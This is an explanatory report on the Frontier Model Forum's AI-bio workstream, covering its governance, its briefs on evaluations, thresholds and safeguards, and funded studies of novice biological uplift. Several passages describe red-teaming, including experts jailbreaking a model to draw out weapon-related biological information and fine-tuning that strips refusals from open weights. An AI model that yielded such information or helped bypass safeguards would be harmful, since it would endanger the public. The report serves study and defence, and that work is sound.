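# The Frontier Model Forum's AI-bio workstream: origins, membership and organization

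## How the Forum was founded and who controls it, 2023 to 2024

The AI-bio workstream is a standing programme of the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit that six large AI companies fund and use to develop shared safety practices for their most capable models. The workstream, which was running by August 2024, addresses the risk that such models could help someone cause harm with biology. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it aims to develop common views among developers on threat models (who might cause harm, by what route, and where AI could help them), safety evaluations, safeguards, and the thresholds at which a developer should test a model further or protect it better. The companies' own specialists supply much of the expertise, and the Forum also seeks out researchers in fields such as virology and pandemic preparedness.

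A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. Specialised models trained on biological or chemical data are a separate category. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) told the US government's AI Safety Institute that it focuses on general-purpose AI and would comment mainly on how the two kinds of model interact.

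Biosafety usually means preventing accidents in biological work, such as laboratory leaks. Biosecurity means keeping biological knowledge, materials and tools from people who would deliberately misuse them. The Forum often writes "biosafety" where a biologist would write "biosecurity", and most of the work it calls biosafety concerns deliberate misuse.

### Why developers worried about biology

The worry is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. Papers and textbooks on dangerous pathogens were public long before chatbots, so a model adds danger only if it gets someone further than those sources would, for instance by helping a novice work out why an experiment failed.

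By mid-2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model, including how to design and acquire weapons. The experts first defined what kind of information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, since doing harm usually takes many correct steps in a row. They learned to jailbreak the model, meaning to write prompts that bypass its safeguards, and they worked without the monitoring that covers public users.

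Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that the model sometimes produced detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and that larger models did better. It thought that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some tasks possible for them for the first time. It judged both effects small at the time but growing fast, and feared real harm within two to three years. It also found that filtering the model's output and changing its training reduced the danger.

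All this was expert judgement. Anthropic published no scores and had not yet measured uplift, because comparing the model with a search engine was among the experiments it still wanted to run. Three years later, in a brief of 31 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still described biological misuse as a risk that "may become more significant", now because AI agents were learning to operate specialised biological tools.

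### The launch of July 2023

Anthropic published those findings on 26 July 2023, the day on which it, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum. In the joint launch text, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the four companies set out four objectives:

- to advance AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
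- to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support uses of AI against large social problems.

The founding companies promised to create a public library of evaluations and secure channels for sharing information about risks in the Forum's first year. They named several research topics, including adversarial robustness and interpretability, but not biology. The closest reference to biology in the launch text is early cancer detection, which the companies listed among the beneficial uses of AI.

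The Forum's biological focus has an earlier source. On 21 July, five days before the launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include every present member of the Forum. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, including ways in which AI could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". They also agreed to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, which could set up technical working groups on priority concerns. The four founders did not cite that pledge in their launch text, but the Forum closely fits it.

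Biology first appeared in the Forum's own publications in October 2023, in *What is Red Teaming?*, a short paper on the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper consists mostly of four case studies, one from each founder. Microsoft and Google DeepMind described work that was not specifically about biology. OpenAI listed biorisk among the specialities of the 41 outside experts who had tested GPT-4. Anthropic described its biology project again, with some changes. In July it had written that models without safeguards could speed up misuse. In October it wrote this about "future generations" of models and left out its earlier point about tasks that a bad actor could not otherwise do.

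This was one member's finding in a joint publication, though The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse" of biology* presented it as a warning from the Forum. In 2023, the companies had each promised the White House they would do biological testing, but the Forum had no programme of its own for it.

### The first executive director

The founders announced Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director on 25 October 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, where he had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Chris Meserole* describes a background in interpretable machine learning and computational social science. At Brookings he had organised an unofficial US-China dialogue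 on AI and national security, and he had co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism. His field was the governance of technology, and the profile lists no biological work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* listed the duties the founders gave Meserole, which repeated the four objectives of the Forum's launch almost word for word and still did not include biology. It also introduced the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million.

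### Who counts as a frontier developer

Membership depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has changed its definition. In the launch text, the founders defined frontier models as large models that could do many kinds of task and whose capabilities exceeded those of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers only models more capable than any already on the market. The White House commitments had the same scope, applying to models more powerful than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. That scope makes sense for a promise about future testing, but it is an odd test for membership, since a company could pass one month and fail the next because a rival had released a better model.

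The definition in force by June 2026 is looser. On its About page, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model "widely deployed for at least 12 months", whether on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. If one company releases the world's best model in January, a rival's weaker model released in October still qualifies, provided that it beats everything in wide use since the previous October. The Forum says it deliberately includes close followers as well as the leader because it wants more organisations that can contribute to its work.

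Legislators instead set a fixed threshold of computing power, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer) in EU law and 10^26 FLOP in the state laws of California and New York. A model above a fixed threshold stays covered however far the field advances, whereas a company that stops improving will eventually fall outside the Forum's relative definition.

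### Amazon and Meta join

Two more companies, Amazon and Meta, joined on 20 May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum said that both had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. The full criteria, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, fall under three heads:

- **Capability.** A firm must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. In 2023 the founders had asked for firms that develop *and* deploy them.
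- **Safety record.** A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and disclose its guidelines for handling them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports research, including evaluations by third parties.
- **Contribution.** A firm must take part in the Forum's activities and fund its safety work for at least three years.

These are real conditions, including the one about delaying a release. But an applicant presents its evidence to a body that its competitors oversee, and none of the criteria concerns biology. Biology was relevant in Meta's case because the company then published the weights of its main models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone could download and adapt them. Anthropic had warned in its July 2023 post that bad actors might extract harmful biological capabilities in this way. Nick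 Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed Meta's membership as part of the company's commitment to "a safer and open AI ecosystem", and nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned the weights.

No firm appears to have joined or left since May 2024. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, showed no notice of either after that date. Five of the six members supplied statements for the Forum's late 2026 announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and Meta did not. That is weak evidence that Meta has left, and if the three-year funding commitment runs from the date of joining, it binds Meta until May 2027. Elon Musk's AI company and all the Chinese developers are still not members.

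### Legal form and board

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, or business league, under US tax law, which means it is a non-profit that exists to further its members' common interests. Chambers of commerce and trade associations have the same status, which is distinct from that of a charity. Member firms fund the Forum through fees. Meserole runs it, and an operating board of the members' representatives oversees him.

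A business league is legally allowed to lobby. On launch day, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum states that it does not lobby, though by September 2026 it had listed five formal comments to US agencies and one appearance before a House subcommittee. US lobbying-disclosure law exempts public comments and testimony of this kind, so the Forum's statement can be accurate even though it presents the industry's position to officials.

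The latest annual report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, names one board member for each firm.

| Member firm | Board member | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
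| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Going by these titles, at least four of the six (Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker) hold policy or public-affairs posts. Crampton's job is internal governance, and Foster's printed title seems to omit what she directs. Nobody on the board has a scientific title, which is normal for a trade body. A programme on pathogens is therefore overseen mainly by people who manage their companies' relations with governments, though policy staff can commission good science.

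The founders planned to give outsiders a role through an Advisory Board. In July 2023 they wrote that the Forum would establish the board "over the coming months", with members from a diversity of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. They repeated the promise in October in nearly the same words. There is no evidence that the Forum ever formed the board. The annual report and the About page do not describe one, and the Forum's news list up to September 2026 does not mention one being formed. The AI Safety Fund was to have an advisory committee that included independent experts, but the committee's task was to support the fund's administrator, and it had no say over the Forum's strategy.

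### The objection that companies oversee themselves

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in October 2023, within days of the red-teaming paper, that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". He meant the industry in general, but the point applies to the Forum, whose members fund it and hold every seat on its board. Futurism had objected at the launch that no government could enforce the Forum's rules through fines or prosecution, which left it "mostly symbolic". The White House commitments had a similar gap. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

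In the launch text, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, had agreed that AI "requires oversight and governance" and argued that the companies building the most powerful models needed to align on safety practices, which the Forum could help them do quickly. The founders also said the Forum would contribute to the work of governments. This is a fair case for cooperation, since few people outside these companies had tested such models at length in 2023, but it does not answer Sunak's question about who checks the results. Anthropic came closer to an answer in its own post that day, which called for new and impartial third parties to carry out national-security evaluations. The Forum requires its members to support third-party evaluations but gives no third party a seat.

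By September 2026 three of the founders wanted a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the effort. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says the model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, again without government oversight. Stan lists Clegg, who has since left Meta, among the recent critics of industry self-policing.

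In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, 李 describes the planned body as having more power to act than the Forum, possibly including a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new body would help, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution.

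## How the workstream was set up and what its expert meetings produced, 2024 to 2025

On 29 August 2024, thirteen months after its launch, the Frontier Model Forum announced five workstreams. Three dealt with specific threats: biology, cyberattacks, and the security of frontier models. The other two were general and covered safety evaluations and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer commits to testing for certain dangers and acting on the results. At the AI Seoul Summit that May, every member firm had promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Biology was a practical matter for the members because each had to decide what its framework would cover.

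By then, the Forum had published the first paper from its evaluations workstream. Of the three workstreams on specific threats, biology was the furthest along. The Forum already had a standing group of biosafety experts from its member firms and had begun holding workshops with outside specialists from academia, industry and government. It had only begun to convene internal experts on cyberattacks and security, and it mentioned no outside workshops on those topics.

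The list of workstreams has changed twice since. In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum named four: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks. Evaluations no longer had their own workstream, and the Forum listed its general papers on them under frameworks. By 2026 the Forum had added AI-Nuclear to its website menu, bringing the total back to five. The Forum's page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* sets out nearly the same aims as the AI-Bio workstream and the same rule that experts must review material before it is published.

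### Aims and scope

The Frontier Model Forum says AI-bio aims for "shared understandings" and "common approaches", which are modest goals. The workstream does not test or certify models, and no membership criterion requires a firm to follow its papers. Its influence depends on the members' specialists reaching agreement and taking it back to their own companies.

The workstream deals with specialised models, such as protein-design tools, mainly where general-purpose models might use them. Specialised tools are usually hard to operate without training, but a general-purpose model might guide an untrained person through one or operate it on its own.

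In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), its reply of 3 December to the US AI Safety Institute, the Forum wrote that "minimal threat modeling" existed for such combinations, and it asked for three kinds of research:

- threat models specific to the combination
- evaluations to test those threat models, including whether a language model can run a specialised tool independently
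- studies of what language models can contribute at each stage of creating a biological threat, particularly at the scientific bottlenecks.

It also suggested that government AI safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for how much of a biological test to publish. Three months later the Forum published its own proposal on that question.

### How the expert meetings work

According to the annual report, the Frontier Model Forum held "bi-monthly" meetings of a working group of internal and external experts. The word can mean twice a month or every two months.

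The Frontier Model Forum later advertised for an *AI Biosecurity Manager* to write memos for participants to read before meetings, run the workshops, collect comments from member firms' experts, oversee the drafting of papers and help "drive forward consensus viewpoints". Forum staff therefore frame the question before the experts meet and write up the answer afterwards. This is an ordinary way to run a working group, but it gives the staff a good deal of influence over what counts as agreement.

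The Forum does not publish the names of those who attend its expert meetings, the minutes, or any record of who disagreed with what, so outsiders cannot check how the experts' input is used. Footnotes in its papers mention some disagreements, but without names or numbers. Readers also cannot tell how many of the outside experts were independent of the member firms. Individuals who work on dangerous pathogens may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but institutions can be more open. The Forum named the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation as its workshop partner in its first nuclear paper, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, but has named no such partner in the AI-bio papers.

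The main public products of the meetings are four short papers, called issue briefs, published between December 2024 and July 2025. The Forum says the meetings informed three of them and that similar expert discussions informed the fourth.

### Types of evaluation, December 2024

In *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (20 December 2024), the Frontier Model Forum sorted existing tests by method and subject. It distinguished three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically. In a red-team exercise, people probe a model interactively, as Anthropic's experts did in 2023. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, and can take place on a computer or in a laboratory, as in a trial that the Forum later helped to fund. The four subjects are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning,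 hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate biological work. Developers usually run these tests before they add safeguards, to see what the model can do at its most dangerous. Safeguard evaluations then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place.

Only controlled studies measure uplift directly, and they were among the less common methods. The Forum's appendix lists 18 public papers, posts and model reports that describe or mention such tests. Twelve used benchmarks and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one method. The Forum said it would next map specific threat models onto these categories to find the gaps, but none of the three later briefs contains that map. The reporting rules that the Forum proposed the following March would bar it from publishing a complete version, because they restrict fully specified threat models to trusted experts.

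### Who may see the results, March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published on 18 March 2025, sets out those rules. If a developer publishes how it tested a model, other researchers can repeat the test, find its faults and decide whether to believe the result. But the same details may create an information hazard, by teaching someone how to cause harm, or an attention hazard, by pointing them to a danger they would otherwise have missed. The Forum therefore divided information into three tiers, to be shared with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

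As a harmless example, a developer might write 200 questions about why a culture of baker's yeast might fail to grow. Suppose its model answers 71% correctly and biology students answer 58% of the same questions correctly. If the developer treated this as an AI-bio safety evaluation, it would divide the information among the tiers roughly as follows.

| Tier | Who sees it | What they see in the yeast example |
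|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The purpose of the test, the field (microbiology), the type of test, one sample question, the model's name, the students' level of training, the scoring method, both scores, and the test's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted experts, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Who might misuse this skill and how, the detailed design of the test, a full interpretation of the 71%, and the techniques that raised the model's score |
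| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, the evaluator or government agencies | Any prompt that defeated the model's safeguards, the specific training data, and the private set of questions |

The Forum marked eight of its 18 kinds of information as dependent on what the test finds, so the result can change their tier. If the yeast test had exposed a serious weakness in one model, the developer might have told trusted experts that a weakness existed without identifying the model or the method. It could have shared the details more widely after fixing the fault, or after a set period such as 12 months.

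The experts did not fully agree on where to draw these lines. Many wanted developers to publicly disclose the techniques they use to get the best performance out of a model, such as giving it tools or extra training. There was "not sufficient consensus", so the Forum put that information in the second tier. This omission is important because outside readers who don't know the techniques cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not try very hard.

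Some experts also argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Such a result reveals little that could be misused, and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but it leaves the public with less information about the models that pose the greatest risk.

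The Forum cites both commercial confidentiality and the risk of misuse as reasons for withholding training data and custom benchmarks. When a report omits a detail, readers cannot tell which reason applied.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they wrote after consulting 23 experts. They cite the Forum's work on evaluations and information hazards and agree that developers should leave out sensitive details, but they ask developers to give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and to print that body's statement in the public report. The Forum's second tier lets trusted experts see the evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public that the experts have seen it or what they concluded.

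Companies did not always publish even what the Forum thought safe to publish. The brief recommends that a report on a benchmark include one sample question, with any hazardous words removed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found no sample question in the three reports it checked, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had issued between April and June 2025, shortly after the brief. None of the reports fully described the techniques behind the scores, either. Three reports are a small sample, and the companies may have planned some of the tests before March. Still, all three companies belong to the Forum, and the brief recommends including only one redacted question.

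The Forum is similarly cautious about its own work. On the workstream's page, it promises to publish only "after careful review and deliberation by domain experts". It does not say who the reviewers are, what criteria they use, or whether they have ever stopped a paper. The rule is sensible for this subject, but it means the briefs probably understate what the meetings produce, because the experts would keep any detailed threat model they agreed on to themselves.

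### The non-expert threshold, May 2025

By the spring of 2025 all six member firms had published frameworks, and the Forum could compare them. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, dated 12 May 2025, distinguished four bases for setting a threshold: what a model can do, how far it would help someone carry out a defined harmful scenario, the computing power used in training, and a numerical estimate of risk. Numerical risk is the most direct measure but the hardest to estimate. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor guide to what a model can do in biology. Most of the firms had chosen capability as a workable compromise.

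The Forum found that the frameworks shared one core idea, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other resources available to them. The brief reproduces the firms' thresholds, which differ noticeably in wording.

| Member firm | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
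|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None specified |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor, at its "critical" level | None specified |
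| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

If a developer compares each new model with whatever is available that year, every model may look only slightly more useful than the last, even as the total help keeps growing. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this but becomes less realistic over time. The Forum left open which baseline to use, what "significant" means, and which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. It recommended that developers weigh several kinds of evidence together, because no single test was likely to settle the matter.

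Crossing the threshold is meant to trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards. It does not show that an attack has become likely, because knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this point mathematically. They treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

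P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 50% chance of having the right knowledge and a 1% chance of succeeding at the practical work. Their overall chance is 0.5%, and a model that supplied perfect knowledge would raise it only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues add that simply multiplying the chances like this understates the danger when a practical step can be done in several ways.

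The Forum claimed a consensus among the companies and across the wider AI biosafety community. The claim about the companies is easy to check because the Forum reproduced their thresholds in an appendix. As evidence of agreement in the wider community, it offered a few citations and its own unpublished discussions. Full agreement covered only thresholds for helping low-skilled actors. Several firms also had thresholds for helping trained scientists, but these varied more.

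Later evidence suggests that the agreement was mostly in the wording. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as they stood in mid-2026 and still found a common idea at the lower level, but judged the convergence "only textual". By then Anthropic had written that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its own lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues also tried to derive a common numerical minimum for biology, but found the evidence too thin. The Forum's brief had listed most of these difficulties as open questions in 2025, and a year later the firms still had no shared way to measure what they had agreed on.

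### Safeguards against misuse, July 2025

On 30 July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which covers what a developer can do once a model is capable enough to worry about. It groups safeguards by function:

- **Capability limitation** keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data.
- **Behavioural alignment** trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
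- **Detection and intervention** monitors what users ask and what the model answers.
- **Access control** restricts who can use the model or some of its abilities.
- **Ecosystem measures** help others to defend themselves, for example by supporting companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The Forum also sorted safeguards by whether they operate inside the model, in the system around it, or in society. Refusal training and automatic monitoring were already common among developers, but the Forum marked about half of the technical methods as experimental or only proposed. One of these, "false learning", would train a model on plausible but wrong instructions so that a would-be attacker fails. It could also mislead honest researchers.

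The brief is most useful in explaining what can go wrong with each method. Filtering can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and monitoring can block legitimate science. Further training can undo a model's refusals, which is a particular problem when anyone can download its weights. The Forum therefore argued for several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. It also argued that developers' own safeguards may matter less over time, because cheaper training lets others build equally capable models without safeguards. That makes measures outside the AI industry more important, although the Forum noted that the law did not then require DNA companies to screen their orders.

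The Forum did not say which combination works best, because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. It also left out methods for protecting the safeguards themselves, such as preventing jailbreaks. A developer could use the brief to check for options it had overlooked, but would need its own tests to choose among them. The Forum listed AI agents that can operate specialised biological tools as one subject for future work, and returned to it a year later in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

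## Research the Forum paid for, 2024 to 2026

The issue briefs left open how much a model helps a novice in practice. Expert discussion could not settle that, so the Forum also funded two tests of models' knowledge about dangerous microbes and a laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do the practical work.

### The AI Safety Fund

The two tests were projects of the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum announced in October 2023. The Forum's four founding companies paid into the fund, along with four philanthropic backers: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. As of December 2025, the Forum put the fund at $12 million, four times the Forum's own operating revenue for the 2025 financial year.

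The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. Researchers who test the companies' products now get their grants from the Forum, which the companies control, rather than from an outside body. The Forum's annual report does not mention the advisory committee that the founders had promised for the fund.

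The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The annual report does not give the share of either sum that went to biology. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, but Meserole writes in his letter in the same report that the fund allocated more than $10 million. Grants outside the two rounds might explain the difference.

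The Forum also makes grants directly, and the laboratory trial appears to be one of these. In *Latest from the FMF*, a mid-2025 announcement of all three projects, the Forum credits the two tests to the fund but says that it was paying for the trial itself, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The researchers who ran the trial thank the Forum, not the fund. They also thank the Packard Foundation, which backs the fund but seems to have supported the trial separately.

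Neither the announcement nor the annual report explains how the AI-bio workstream influenced the choice of projects. The clearest link is in the trial's acknowledgements, which list specialists from all six member firms and two people from the Forum as having helped with design and operations. People like these attend the workstream's meetings, but nothing in the acknowledgements shows that the meetings produced the idea or shaped the design.

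### Two tests of knowledge

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about problems that come up in virus research, and many of the questions include original photographs or microscope images. Each question presents a list of statements, and the test-taker must pick out every correct one. Even with only four statements, a random guess would be right about once in 16 tries. SecureBio shares the questions with companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

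In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Newer models have done better. *Bio hazards*, a magazine article, gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in 2026, apparently on the same test, and compares them to the scores of teams of top virologists. Novices who used AI scored 28%, much lower than the newer models scored on their own. According to the article, results like these influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards.

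Nemesys Insights, the other recipient, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It organised them around the steps leading to an attack, so a developer can see where a model might be most helpful and concentrate its safeguards there. In December 2025 the Forum still described the prompts and the research papers about them as forthcoming, pending a review for information hazards.

Both tests examine the model alone. A high score shows that useful knowledge is available, but a beginner still has to ask for it, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work by hand. Measuring whether beginners can do this with a model's help requires a controlled study.

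### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They call the study the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured the models' capabilities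 rather than the companies' safeguards.

Participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks. Three of these, the core sequence, together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and stated the goal of each task, but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose their own materials, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

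Five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks.

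| Task | Succeeded with internet and AI | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

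### How much the trial rules out

With nine successes in total, the main comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect the gap they had planned for, with 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group finishing. They calculated that, with so few finishing, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

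They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated a 1.4-fold gain from AI on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with AI, with an interval of about 15 to 52. That interval includes no gain or a small loss, but a fivefold gain is well outside it.

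The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Its upper limit, a 2.6-fold gain, isn't trivial either, because it would more than double the number of people who can do a difficult task.

The researchers also tracked how many participants reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, but it suggests that AI helped people get started. Some of them might have finished with more time.

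Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. In other ways the study was harder than a real attempt, because they had only eight weeks and could not ask other people for help, even on internet forums.

### What experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, but they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, about 1.3-fold, which is close to the pooled estimate. There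 were only 17 virologists, so this may be luck.

Many forecasters revised their view of the danger only a little. The median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters put the chance at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently regarded laboratory skill as one of several parts of the risk.

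A computer-based study published in the same month as the trial found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than the novices with AI.

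Both studies used models of about the same age, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues set problems that a model could often answer by itself, so a novice could do better by accepting its answer. No model could do the laboratory work for the participants in the trial. Some of Zhang's novices also had experience testing or prompting AI, whereas 40% of the trial's AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

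### Lack of skill or bad advice

One explanation for the small effect is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words. If that was the main obstacle, better chatbots might not change the result much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that wrong advice was part of the problem. It looked at one task that began with a choice of materials, which a computer could work out. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the practical work appeared to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out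 of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% using the original count.

Nobody can know how many of the others would have failed later anyway, and this was only one of the five tasks. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift.

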